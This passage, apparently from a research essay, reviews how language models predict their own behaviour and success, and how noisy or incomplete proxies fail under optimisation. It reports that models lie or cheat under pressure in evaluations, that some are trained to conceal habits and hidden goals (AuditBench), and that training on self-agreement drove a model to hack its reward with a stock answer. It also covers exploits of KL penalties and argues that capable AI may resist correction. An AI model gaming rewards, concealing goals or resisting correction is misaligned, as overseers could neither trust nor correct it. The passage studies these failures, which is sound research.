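All these agents are uncomputable idealisations. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning a program can produce guesses that eventually approach the oracle's answers. However, the program gives no indication of how close its current guesses are, so an agent cannot tell when to rely on them. The guarantees for Self-AIXI and AIQI also concern the long run and do not specify how much experience the agent needs.

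Wyeth doubts that the theory of AIXI can directly explain how an agent should use limited computing power. An agent with unlimited power has no use for a calculator or scratch paper and never has to decide when to stop thinking. Catt and colleagues expect Self-AIXI to perform well even if its hypotheses contain only a policy close to the optimal one, but they leave the detailed analysis to later work. They also warn that their guarantees no longer hold if a black-box predictor replaces the Bayesian self-model. The neural networks in current AI systems would count as such predictors, and Douglas and colleagues' small trained models misjudged their own future moves.

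The theory is more useful for showing which problems extra computing power would not solve. The agent that never jumps into the water has unlimited computing power but still lacks evidence about what it would do there. A real agent could look for that evidence where mistakes do little harm, for instance by wading into the shallows first. But swimming in shallow water is evidence about deep water only if the agent behaves the same way in both, and its self-model may be wrong about that too.

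## How well do AI models predict and judge themselves?

The guarantees for universal agents do not cover language models, so researchers test them directly. They ask a model what it would do, or whether it will succeed, and compare the answer with what happens. Models usually overestimate their chances of success, and other models can often predict a model's general tendencies as well as it can itself. Some researchers also train a model on its own judgments, which can raise accuracy at first and then cause it to collapse.

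### Choices in hypothetical cases

A model can predict its own behaviour correctly without self-knowledge. For example, a model that expects to answer "4" when asked for 2 + 2 may simply know arithmetic. To show privileged self-knowledge, a model must predict itself better than an outside observer with the same information could.

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. They trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict features of its own answers, such as the second character, and then tested it on new kinds of questions. It was right 48.5% of the time. They also trained GPT-4o, a stronger model, on just as many examples of Llama's behaviour, and it predicted Llama's answers correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted itself better than Llama predicted GPT-4o.

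This advantage appeared only for short answers. The models could not usefully predict the main character of a story they would write. Llama was also no better than GPT-4o at predicting whether Llama would change its answer when asked "Are you sure?" (74.5% correct, against 76.5% for GPT-4o). Binder and colleagues suggest that a model works out its answer internally and then reports the feature it was asked about, which is possible only if the answer is short.

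*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) compared 21 open models' judgements about language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, with the probabilities the models assigned to the sentences. A model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched the probabilities of a nearly identical model.

The broadest test covers tendencies instead of single answers. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured how often models gave in to pushback, cheated, lied under pressure and so on in nine evaluations. They tested six small and medium-sized models and three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), the latter with and without reasoning. Each model forecast how its behaviour would vary from one situation to another. The table gives the average correlation between forecasts and behaviour,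 where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless:

| Information given | Model's forecast about itself | Same question about AI agents in general | Forecast from other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 (their forecasts about themselves) |
| The model's past behaviour | 0.19 | not reported here | 0.28 (a separate model as analyst) |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 (their forecasts about themselves) |

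More information improved the forecasts, but asking the model about itself did not. Averaging how the other models had behaved gave a correlation of 0.53. The models did differ from one another, especially in tasks with tools and company policies, so self-knowledge could have improved on that average. Forecasts based on the exact questions did improve on it a little, but a model could achieve that by reading the questions well.

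Asking models about themselves rather than about a generic AI agent had one clear effect. When they had only a description to go on, and a high rate of the behaviour would be harmful, they put their own rate about 15 percentage points below the generic agent's. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that nobody should be reassured when a model says it would not do something.

Studies of preferences also find that what models say differs from what they do. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), seven models chose between hypothetical outcomes so consistently that a single ranking predicted 94.4% of their other choices, yet the paper reports a gap between these preferences and the models' behaviour. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) found that preferences inferred from choices under uncertainty described later actions substantially better than stated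 preferences did.

Some of the preferences that models state may come from the way the question is asked. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" instead of choosing. When stating their preferences, they gave one of these neutral answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. A test that forces a choice would record a preference in all those cases, even if the model had none.

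### Forecasting success

Forecasts of success are easier to check, and they matter more for an agent deciding what to attempt. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate, before attempting each of 1,140 programming tasks, their chance of solving it. Every model was overconfident, although most gave somewhat higher chances to the tasks they could solve.

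Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, used 100 harder tasks from real software projects. One copy of a model did the work, and another copy estimated the chance of success before, during or after the attempt. The ranking score is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would score 0.50:

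| Model | Actual success | Average forecast after reviewing the work | Ranking score before the attempt | Ranking score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Seeing the finished work did not help the models tell successes from failures, and may have made them slightly worse at it. With only 100 tasks, the differences for individual models could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code reassures the reviewer. In one case, the estimated chance of success rose from 45% before the attempt to 82% afterwards, although the code was wrong.

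Doubts that arose during the work were not informative either. Between the one-quarter and three-quarter points of the work, Opus 4.5's average forecast of success fell from 58% to 17%. It fell by 46 percentage points on tasks the model went on to solve and by 38 on tasks it failed. In a similar experiment by Barkan and colleagues, Claude Sonnet models became more confident as they worked. In that experiment, the agent forecast its own success after each step, whereas Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate copy of the agent for the forecast.

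Asking the reviewer to look for bugs reduced overconfidence. Calibration error, the average gap between forecasts and actual success rates among tasks with similar forecasts, fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Opus 4.5. But for GPT-5.2-Codex, the instruction lowered forecasts for successes and failures by about the same amount, so the model got no better at telling good work from bad. A simple statistical correction cut the error further, to 0.01, but did not improve this ability either.

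Newer models are not reliably better calibrated. In Barkan and colleagues' first experiment, overconfidence fell steadily across successive Claude models, but the GPT and Llama families showed no such trend. On longer tasks, models trained to reason did no better than others. Blandfort and Pawar detected no difference in how well frontier and smaller models described their own tendencies, though they could not rule out a small improvement. The newest models in the two studies of task success are about a year old, and Barkan and colleagues warned that calibration could improve quickly.

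### When overconfidence costs money

Barkan and colleagues also tested whether bad forecasts lead to bad decisions. They offered each model a series of nine contracts, any of which it could decline. Each contract paid $1 if the model solved a programming task and cost it $1 if it failed. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could solve about half of them. Accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while a perfect forecaster would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

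If a contract pays $1 for success and loses $1 for failure, and p is the chance of success, it is worth p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1 dollars, on average. At a forecast of 60%, the expected gain is 20 cents, so the model accepts. If its true chance is 30%, accepting loses 40 cents on average, while declining would lose nothing. Like the agent that put off its job, the model has overestimated its own reliability.

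The models' choices were close to rational given their forecasts, so the poor results came mainly from the forecasts. GPT-4.1 remained overconfident after repeated failures, and its average profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to accept only about half the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profit rose. It avoided some losses by becoming more cautious, but it did not get better at telling which tasks it could solve.

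Training on real outcomes can improve an agent's forecasts of its own success. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, used a proper scoring rule to reward an agent for accurately stating its chance of success at each step of simulated household tasks. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The agent could in principle have earned a better score by failing predictably, but its success rate did not fall. It learned to recognise from the first step which tasks it would fail, but was less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

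### Traits learned in training

Models can sometimes describe preferences they learned from examples. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters. One character, for example, chose between flats using random weights for features such as size and ceiling height. The training data contained 50 choices for each character but not the weights.

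The models then reported how much weight they gave each feature. These reports correlated with the weights inferred from their choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01 for the original models, which had not seen the examples, so general knowledge could not explain the result. After training on correct reports for half the characters, the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75.

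This is self-knowledge, but anyone who saw enough of the choices could estimate the weights, as the researchers did. Such self-knowledge may also require a fairly large model. In a similar experiment with the Qwen3 family, *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) found accurate reports of random preferences only in the 32-billion-parameter model. Its accurate reports appeared late in training, after it had learned to make most of the right choices.

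Models are much worse at reporting an unusual trait when the question gives no hint of it. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models to have particular habits, such as adding errors when asked to fix spelling. When asked whether they had any unusual characteristics, the models described the habit less than 10% of the time, and larger models did no better. The researchers then trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to make many such models report their habits. The adapter raised the rate for new habits of the same general kinds to 37.7% in the smallest model and 77.3% in the largest, which had 14 billion parameters.

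A similar adapter for Llama models also helped with AuditBench, a set of 56 models each trained to conceal a habit. An AI investigator using the adapter identified the habit 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. But when a model had 52 habits that all served one hidden goal, the adapter revealed 16 of the habits and never the goal.

Researchers disagree about whether any of this counts as introspection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, re-examined experiments in which models predicted labels derived from their own internal activity. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did just as well, so the task did not require introspection. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that a model predicts its own behaviour better than other models can, but says this does not show that it is aware of its own processing.

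Blandfort and Pawar offer a way to reconcile the results. A model computes a short answer in one run through its network, so training can teach it to report a feature of that answer, but no single run contains how often it gives in to pushback across hundreds of conversations. They also trained models on records of the models' own behaviour. This improved some forecasts but changed the behaviour, so the forecasts partly described how the models behaved before the training. A correct forecast would have to be a fixed point, meaning that it stays true after the model is trained to make it.

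### Agreement as a reward

A model can also judge answers it has already given, and some researchers use those judgements as training rewards. This is attractive when nobody has the correct answers. In the most common version, majority voting, each round of training has four steps:

1. The model answers the same question many times.
2. A program finds the most common final answer.
3. Each attempt that gave this answer earns a reward of 1, and the others earn 0.
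4. Training makes the rewarded attempts more likely.

Suppose a method rewards the most common answer, and 14 of 32 attempts give 12 while ten give 15. The 14 attempts are rewarded even if 15 is correct. Other methods reward answers that the model gives with high confidence, or ask the model to grade its own work. Kaddour and colleagues found that, in ordinary reviews, models gave 72% of failed attempts at least a 70% chance of success. Rewarding every attempt with a forecast of at least 70% would therefore reward most failures.

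For a single question, majority voting only strengthens the answer that is already most common. Suppose the wrong answer starts at 40% and the right one at 30%, and each round doubles the odds of the wrong one. After three rounds, the wrong answer is at 84% and the right one at 8%. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that the probability of the most common answer approaches 1, whether or not it is correct. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) points out that even a perfect checker cannot pick out the right answer once it has disappeared from the model's attempts.

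Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems in this way. The model's accuracy on separate tests peaked at about double its level before training. With two of the three training sets, peak accuracy roughly matched the accuracy from training on correct answers. With the third and hardest set, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, just as the reward jumped and the KL divergence from the original model rose sharply. The model had begun to write near-random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question.

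That strategy earns the highest possible reward, because attempts that always give the same answer always agree. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from a smaller model trained on science questions. The model correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also found the right answer to a question about the speed of a wheel but answered 0, and both responses earned full reward.

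### Why some gains last

Majority voting can also teach a model something new. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) discusses an experiment in which majority voting raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority answers on a mathematics test from 66.4% to 85.2%. Strengthening each existing majority could not have done that, because wrong majorities would have stayed wrong.

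Wilson and colleagues' explanation is that a model learns from many questions at once through one shared network. In a typical batch, a question's own reward accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. The effect of wrong rewards depends on whether they push the network in a common direction. The combined push of 100 equal-sized errors is about ten times that of one error if their directions are unrelated, and 100 times if they all push the same way. Correct rewards share a direction, so in a large batch they outweigh errors that don't.

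Tests on five models supported this. Updates from majority votes pointed in nearly the same direction as updates from correct answers. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but the combined update still made a correct answer more likely on 82% of them. Reversing a random 30% of correct rewards left the direction of the update intact, but reversing the same share by a common rule destroyed it. Rewarding confidence also worked less well because it favours one kind of response on every question.

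The collapse to a single answer is an extreme case of a shared error, since a model that always answers 0 agrees with itself on every question. Wilson and colleagues' result concerns individual updates, so it does not guarantee that long training will avoid such an error. Even without a collapse, their model trained on correct answers finished ahead of the one trained on votes. *From the Inside Out* (2026) found an earlier warning sign in another model. Its agreement rose much faster under voting than under training on correct answers, without a matching gain in accuracy.

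Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to prevent or delay the collapse. One is to stop training when accuracy falls on a small set of questions with known answers. Another is to collect all the votes from the original model before training starts, so that the model cannot change the standard by changing its answers. The last is to train on the easiest third of the questions, where learning to solve them may be easier than learning to give a stock answer. The amount of data also matters. When they trained on just 30 test questions, the model soon settled on one answer to each, and its accuracy stayed high.

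A bonus for rare answers can help prevent collapse, depending on where it is added in the calculation. A common training algorithm called GRPO divides each reward's distance from the average by the spread of rewards. If 16 of 32 attempts give the most common answer, each of the others scores −1. If 31 do, the remaining attempt scores about −5.6, so the penalty for differing grows as fewer attempts differ. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* found that a fixed bonus prevented collapse if added before this division but not after it, perhaps because the division also magnifies a bonus added before it.

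Other safeguards monitor whether correct answers are disappearing from the votes. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), such methods reduce the problem, but the reward still depends on the model's own answers. Hathidara's agent learned from more reliable feedback, because the environment determined whether its forecasts were right.

### Are language models self-predictors?

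One argument from 2026 is that language models are best understood as self-predictors that pursue no reward or utility function. When software carries out what a model writes, the model's predictions become actions. An action is then a belief that becomes more likely to be true because the model holds it, like the FixDT robot's belief that its motor will run. A goal is an expected outcome that depends on the model's actions, such as "I will have had a drink" but not "the sun will rise." On this view, models also need a self-model because they must anticipate what people expect of them.

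Supporters point to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which often recognised that a test scenario was artificial but sometimes behaved unethically anyway. An agent trying to look good would have behaved well, whereas a predictor might continue the story as the scenario seemed to suggest.

Blandfort and Pawar's results are a problem for this view, because a good self-predictor should forecast its own behaviour better than other models can. A supporter could reply that the important predictions are the ones a model makes as it writes, not its answers to questions about itself. But a model chooses each word from its own predictions, so those predictions match its behaviour whatever it does. The model that worked out 68.4 grams and then answered 0 was also predicting its next word, and we can't explain why it predicted 0 without mentioning the reward for agreement.

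## When does noise in a proxy make more optimisation useless or harmful?

A model that earns reward by agreeing with itself is exploiting a flaw in its proxy. A proxy can also mislead without any such flaw, simply because it is noisy. The usual way to study this is to write the proxy score as

U = V + X

where V is the true value of an option and X is a random error. Whether harder selection on U keeps paying off depends on how often X takes extreme values compared with V, and on whether X is related to V.

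### Normal errors

If true value V and noise X are independent and normal with mean 0, V makes up the same share of every score on average, as in the correction for the optimizer's curse. With equal variances that share is half, whether the score is 2 or 20, so harder selection always raises the average true value. An imperfect proxy therefore doesn't have to do harm eventually, contrary to a common claim. *Constructing Goodhart* points out that it is surprisingly hard to build a model in which optimising a nearly correct objective is worse than not optimising at all.

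The proxy becomes less informative among the highest-scoring options. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, prove that among options scoring above a threshold m, the correlation between score and true value falls towards zero as m rises. When V and X both have variance 1, the correlation is roughly 1.41/m, or 0.14 at a threshold of 10. The top scores lie close together, so the differences between them are a poor guide to true value, but the average true value keeps rising with m. They prove the same when V and X are correlated, provided the two are jointly normal and V varies more than X.

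### Measuring pressure with best-of-n

Best-of-n sampling is a simple way to optimise a proxy: generate n options and keep the one with the highest score. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has used it to study Goodhart's law because its optimisation pressure is easy to calculate. If no two options tie, the KL divergence between the winner's distribution and that of a single sample is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

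This follows from ranking every possible option by the fraction r of options that it beats. For a single sample, all values of r between 0 and 1 are equally likely. For the winner, r has density n rⁿ⁻¹, because the other n − 1 samples must all score lower. The KL divergence is the average of ln(n rⁿ⁻¹) over the winner's distribution, which equals ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln r, and the average of ln r is −1/n.

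For n = 4, the formula gives 1.386 − 0.750 = 0.636, and for n = 64 it gives 4.159 − 0.984 = 3.175. The table adds what selection achieves when V and X are independent normal variables with variance 1:

| Samples | KL divergence | Average winning score | Winner's average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 3.31 | 1.66 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

Doubling a large n adds only about 0.69 to the KL divergence, so best-of-n suits weak optimisation. OpenAI reports that on tasks such as summarisation, reinforcement learning typically reached a KL divergence of about 10 before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples to reach the same divergence. At the same small KL divergence, though, best-of-n tends to gain more than reinforcement learning.

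Independent normal errors cannot explain why the true objective fell. Something else about the errors must have been different.

### Heavy tails

The tail of a distribution describes how quickly extreme values become rare. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. For example, an error that exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for every x above 1 follows a power law, which is heavy-tailed. An exponential distribution is the borderline case, and a normal distribution has a lighter tail than that.

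Suppose half of all options are useful (V = 1) and half are useless (V = 0), and an agent picks at random from those that score above a threshold. The table shows the share of useful options among those that pass, for three kinds of independent error: normal with a standard deviation of 1, exponential with a mean of 1, and the power law above.

| Threshold | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
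|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 87% | 73% | 89% |
| 4 | 98% | 73% | 70% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 58% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

To pass a threshold t, a useless option needs an error above t, while a useful one needs an error above t − 1. With normal errors, the useful option's advantage grows with the threshold. It is 43 times as likely to pass as a useless one at a threshold of 4, and about 15,000 times as likely at 10. With exponential errors, it is always 2.7 times as likely. With power-law errors, the advantage shrinks from 2.4 times at a threshold of 4 to 1.03 times at 100, because errors above 99 are only slightly more common than errors above 100.

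The same reasoning gives an intuitive proof for other distributions of true value V. If the error X is heavy-tailed, a fixed difference in true value has almost no effect on an option's chance of passing once the threshold t is high enough, so selection leaves ordinary true values in almost the same proportions as before. However, options whose true value alone is close to t could still raise the average. If they made up one in t of the passing options, they would add about t × 1/t = 1. For their contribution to vanish as t grows, the tail of V must be lighter than the tail of X by more than a factor of t.

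Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove this result for independent errors under slightly stricter conditions. As the threshold rises, the average true value returns to what it was before any selection. Conversely, they prove that if the error's tail is sufficiently lighter than exponential, and true value has a finite mean but no upper limit, stricter selection raises the average true value without limit.

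If true value V has a much heavier tail than the error X, extreme scores come almost entirely from V. For power laws, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the correlation between score and true value among the top options then approaches 1. If V and X have the same heavy-tailed distribution, an extreme score is equally likely to come almost entirely from value or almost entirely from error, so selecting on the proxy is risky but still raises true value on average.

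The power-law column also shows that moderate selection can be better than strict selection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang explain that a power-law error above a high level tends to exceed it by an amount proportional to that level. In the example, errors above x average 1.5x. At a score threshold of 10, useless options need an error above 10 to pass, so those that pass have an average score of 15. Useful options have a value of 1 and need an error above only 9, so those that pass average 1 + 1.5 × 9 = 14.5. Among options that pass, a higher score is therefore evidence of lower value.

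### Benign, weak and strong regimes

Majka and El-Mhamdi classify what happens to true value as selection on the proxy becomes extreme:

| Regime | Correlation among top scores | Average true value | Possible with independent error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | Stays positive | Approaches its maximum | Yes |
| Benign | Falls to zero | Approaches its maximum | Yes |
| Weak | Not specified | Stays below some level short of its maximum | Yes |
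| Strong | Not specified | Approaches its minimum | No |

The maximum may be infinite, as it is for normal variables. The terms "strong" and "weak" are not standard. El-Mhamdi and Hoang use "strong" for any case in which score and true value become negatively correlated among the top options. The power-law example meets their definition, but it is weak by the definitions in the table because the share of useful options never falls below 50%.

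The strong regime in the table requires the error to depend on V. If the error is independent of V, fixing it at any value x leaves the average V unchanged. An option with that error passes if V is above t − x, and keeping only options above some level of V cannot lower the average V. This holds for every x, so it holds overall. Selecting on a proxy with independent error can waste effort or lose the gains from milder selection, but on average it is never worse than picking at random.

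The 2024 paper grew out of a post called *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (Thomas and Kwa, 2023). One reader objected to the word "catastrophic", since the agent only ends up where it started. The reply was that the word echoes "catastrophic forgetting", in which a neural network loses an old skill while learning a new one. A random outcome might also be a disaster if the system choosing it is very powerful.

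When error depends on true value, selection can do worse than chance. Suppose the useful options in the example have normal errors and the useless ones have power-law errors. Then 56% of the options that pass a threshold of 2 are useful, compared with 8% at a threshold of 4 and almost none at 10. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the average true value falls without limit, even though the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true value. Worse options have heavier-tailed errors, so they dominate the extreme scores.

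When error and value are dependent, making the error's tail lighter does not always help. In one family of examples from Majka and El-Mhamdi, options with low true value tend to have large power-law errors. If the density of the error falls as 1/x², the average true value above a high threshold m is about 1/m. If the tail is lighter and the density falls as 1/x⁴, the average is about 1/m³ (with errors starting at 1), so true value declines faster as the threshold rises.

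Even normally distributed errors can stop further optimisation from raising true value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true value is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Options with a true value between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a larger spread, and all other options have no error. A very high score then almost always comes from an option in that middle range with a lucky error, so true value stops rising. Kwa and colleagues give its limit as 0, but the limit is 1, because selection still favours the options with the highest true value within that range. If every option had the same normal error distribution, true value would rise without limit. Measuring the best options perfectly therefore makes the outcome worse here, because they no longer benefit from lucky errors.

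### Why a KL penalty may not help

Engineers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to score well on it. To keep the language model from exploiting errors in the reward model, they subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model:

objective = average proxy reward − β × KL(new policy‖original policy)

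A larger β means a stronger penalty on KL divergence from the original model. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the original model's proxy reward is heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average reward and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. If true value is light-tailed, these policies are almost no better than the original model.

The trick is to produce extreme rewards slightly more often. Suppose the original model's reward exceeds x with probability 1/x³. It then exceeds 1,000 once in a billion answers. A policy that raises this to 1% adds at least 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 to the average reward, at a KL divergence of

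0.01 × ln(0.01/10⁻⁹) + 0.99 × ln(0.99) ≈ 0.15

Alternatively, the policy could produce rewards above a million once in 100,000 answers. This also adds at least 10 to the average reward, but the KL divergence is only about 0.0003. The other 99,999 answers are as good as before, so the average true value hardly changes if the extreme rewards come from error. With an exponential tail, adding 10 in this way requires a KL divergence of about 10 however extreme the rewards are, so the penalty works as intended.

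Training may not find such policies. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL divergence would both grow as optimisation gets stronger, which could still raise true value. They also prove that if error and true value are independent and light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises true value without limit. A bounded reward rules out such policies, but it can create a new error. For example, an agent that trades shares would ignore the difference between a large loss and a ruinous one if both received the same minimum reward.

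### Tails in real reward models

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the rewards from two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha (the numbers are billions of parameters). They used each model to score 30,000 random strings of text, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The rewards for the Llama texts looked roughly normally distributed, as did Pythia's rewards for random strings. It was unclear whether Starling's rewards for random strings had heavy tails.

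Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also searched for strings that Starling would reward highly. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33. The Llama model was so unlikely to write it that using it for 1% of answers would result in a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The trick instead needs extreme rewards at a small KL divergence.

The evidence is limited to two fairly small models from 2023, and the search covered a tiny fraction of possible strings. It also concerns the tails of the reward, not of the error within it, although a light-tailed reward usually means a light-tailed error. A larger problem is that true performance had already fallen when other researchers optimised reward models hard, which should not happen if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues think this most likely happened because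 the errors depend on true value, though the reward models in those earlier experiments may have had heavier tails.

### Is independence realistic?

One critic of the 2023 post considered independence implausible for most applications. People choose a proxy because it works in ordinary situations, and optimisation may lead to situations where it is unrelated or opposed to the goal. An expert can judge the quality of an ordinary research proposal fairly well. If the proposal contains superhumanly clever manipulation, the expert's rating may have nothing to do with its quality, and the critic saw no reason to expect the error in that rating to behave like independent noise. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, the critic is worried about extremal failure, whereas the post models regressional failure.

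*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* concedes that error and value are not independent in practice. Complicated plans, for instance, probably have both larger effects and larger rating errors. In the discussion, its authors defended independence as a reasonable starting assumption, because a feature that wins undeserved approval, such as an optimistic tone, may have little effect on a plan's real quality. They agreed that extremal failure is probably more important overall, but they wanted to show that a proxy can fail even when error and value are unrelated. This reply justifies the theorem as a warning, but not the more comforting half of the theory, that strong optimisation is safe when errors are light-tailed, because that half needs independence.

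A simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang shows how a feedback loop can produce large errors. An algorithm recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever they have already seen. The proxy is the user's predicted satisfaction, calculated as if tastes drifted more slowly than they do. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the proxy and true satisfaction correlated at 0.8. But the version with the best proxy score had a true score of 986, while the best true score was 56,539. The errors appeared heavy-tailed, though El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not regard such a simple model as compelling evidence about real systems.

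### Should there be a limit on optimisation?

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue from these results that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation. Developers cannot fully express what they want as a formula, and training does not perfectly achieve even the objective they write down, so there will always be an error between the proxy and the true objective. Nobody can know the tail of that error without a formula for the true objective. Because the error can grow in any direction the proxy leaves unconstrained, they consider the strong regime a "plausible default". They conclude that developers should stop optimising early, leaving a safety margin, or restrict the model's capacity, because nobody can locate the breaking point in advance.

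The claim about the breaking point is well supported. In two examples from El-Mhamdi and Hoang, the error has the same power-law exponent in both, and its standard deviation is 1/256 of the true value's. Stricter selection becomes counterproductive at about the top 1% of scores when true value has an upper limit, but only at about the top one in four million when true value also follows a power law. A developer who knew the size of the error exactly could still misjudge the safe amount of selection by a factor of tens of thousands.

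The claim that harm is the default is harder to accept, because not knowing the tail of the error is no evidence that it is heavy, and the theorems cover only particular families of distributions. Maier and colleagues also define the strong regime partly by a negative correlation between proxy and true value among top scores, and treat it as harmful. If the error is independent of true value, such a correlation only means that true value is falling back towards its original average. Real harm requires the error to depend on true value in an unfavourable way, which is plausible for AI systems but does not follow from not knowing the tail.

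A developer who cannot locate the breaking point cannot tell how large the proposed safety margin should be, and Maier and colleagues offer no method for calculating it. The developer could instead measure the true objective during training and stop when it falls, as OpenAI could do for summaries by asking people to judge them. This needs no forecast of the breaking point, but it works only if people can still judge the results and reverse the damage. Maier and colleagues expect capable AI systems to resist correction, because almost any goal is easier to achieve for a system that keeps running and gains resources. If they are right, stopping after the first sign of harm could be too late. Theorems about noisy proxies neither support nor refute this expectation, which is a separate premise about how AI agents behave.

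## What happens when a proxy leaves out things that matter?

A proxy can do harm even if it has no noise, because it may leave out things that people value. When resources are limited, an agent that maximises the proxy takes them from whatever the proxy does not count. This is one reason to think that human value is fragile, an idea that *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) traces to Yudkowsky in 2009. On this view, optimising the world for a slightly inaccurate description of human values may produce an outcome worth little by people's actual values. Several theorems describe when this happens, but all rely on assumptions that real cases may not meet.

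### Why omitted features fall to their minimum

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world as a list of features that a person values. Each feature has a lowest possible level, and raising any feature uses limited resources. True utility, which measures how well the world meets the person's true objective, depends on all the features, but the agent maximises a proxy that counts only some of them.

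In their example, the designers of a recommender system care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four. Because users' attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. Well-being and diversity are hard to measure, so the proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose that no feature can fall below 0, and that the system starts with plenty of diversity and well-being:

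| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Highest proxy score | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own simulation, true utility likewise rose at first and then fell. It ended below its starting level whichever pair of features they put in the proxy.

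They prove that if the agent settles on a state that maximises the proxy, every omitted feature is at its minimum in that state. Suppose diversity were still above its minimum. The agent could lower diversity slightly without changing the proxy, then spend the freed resources on revenue, which would raise the proxy. The original state therefore did not maximise the proxy, and the same argument works for any other omitted feature.

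The proof does not require the features in the proxy to have value of their own, so it also covers a proxy that people chose only because it correlates with what they want, as Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization*. If a university wants good research but rewards citations, and both take effort, maximising citations drives the quality of research to its minimum, however closely the two were correlated before.

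The proof requires that lowering an omitted feature always frees resources. A factory owner who counts only output may still look after the workers' health, because sick workers produce less. Below some level, lowering their health further would reduce output instead of freeing resources to increase it. Health would then settle at the level that maximises output, which may be less than the workers deserve but is not the minimum.

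### When the loss outweighs the gain

Losing the omitted features is not always bad overall, since the gains in the proxy might outweigh the loss. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a condition for harm, which Neth calls Compactness. It requires that, for every level of true utility, the set of feasible states with at least that much utility is compact (closed and bounded). Roughly, going far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either infeasible or below that level. The condition ignores the features' minimum levels. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that it holds exactly when, for every proxy and every level of true utility, optimisation ends below that level if an omitted feature can fall far enough.

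Neth tests this condition on an example with two features, happiness (x) and beauty (y). True utility is x + y, but the proxy is x alone. Neither feature can fall below 0, and resources limit them to states where

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

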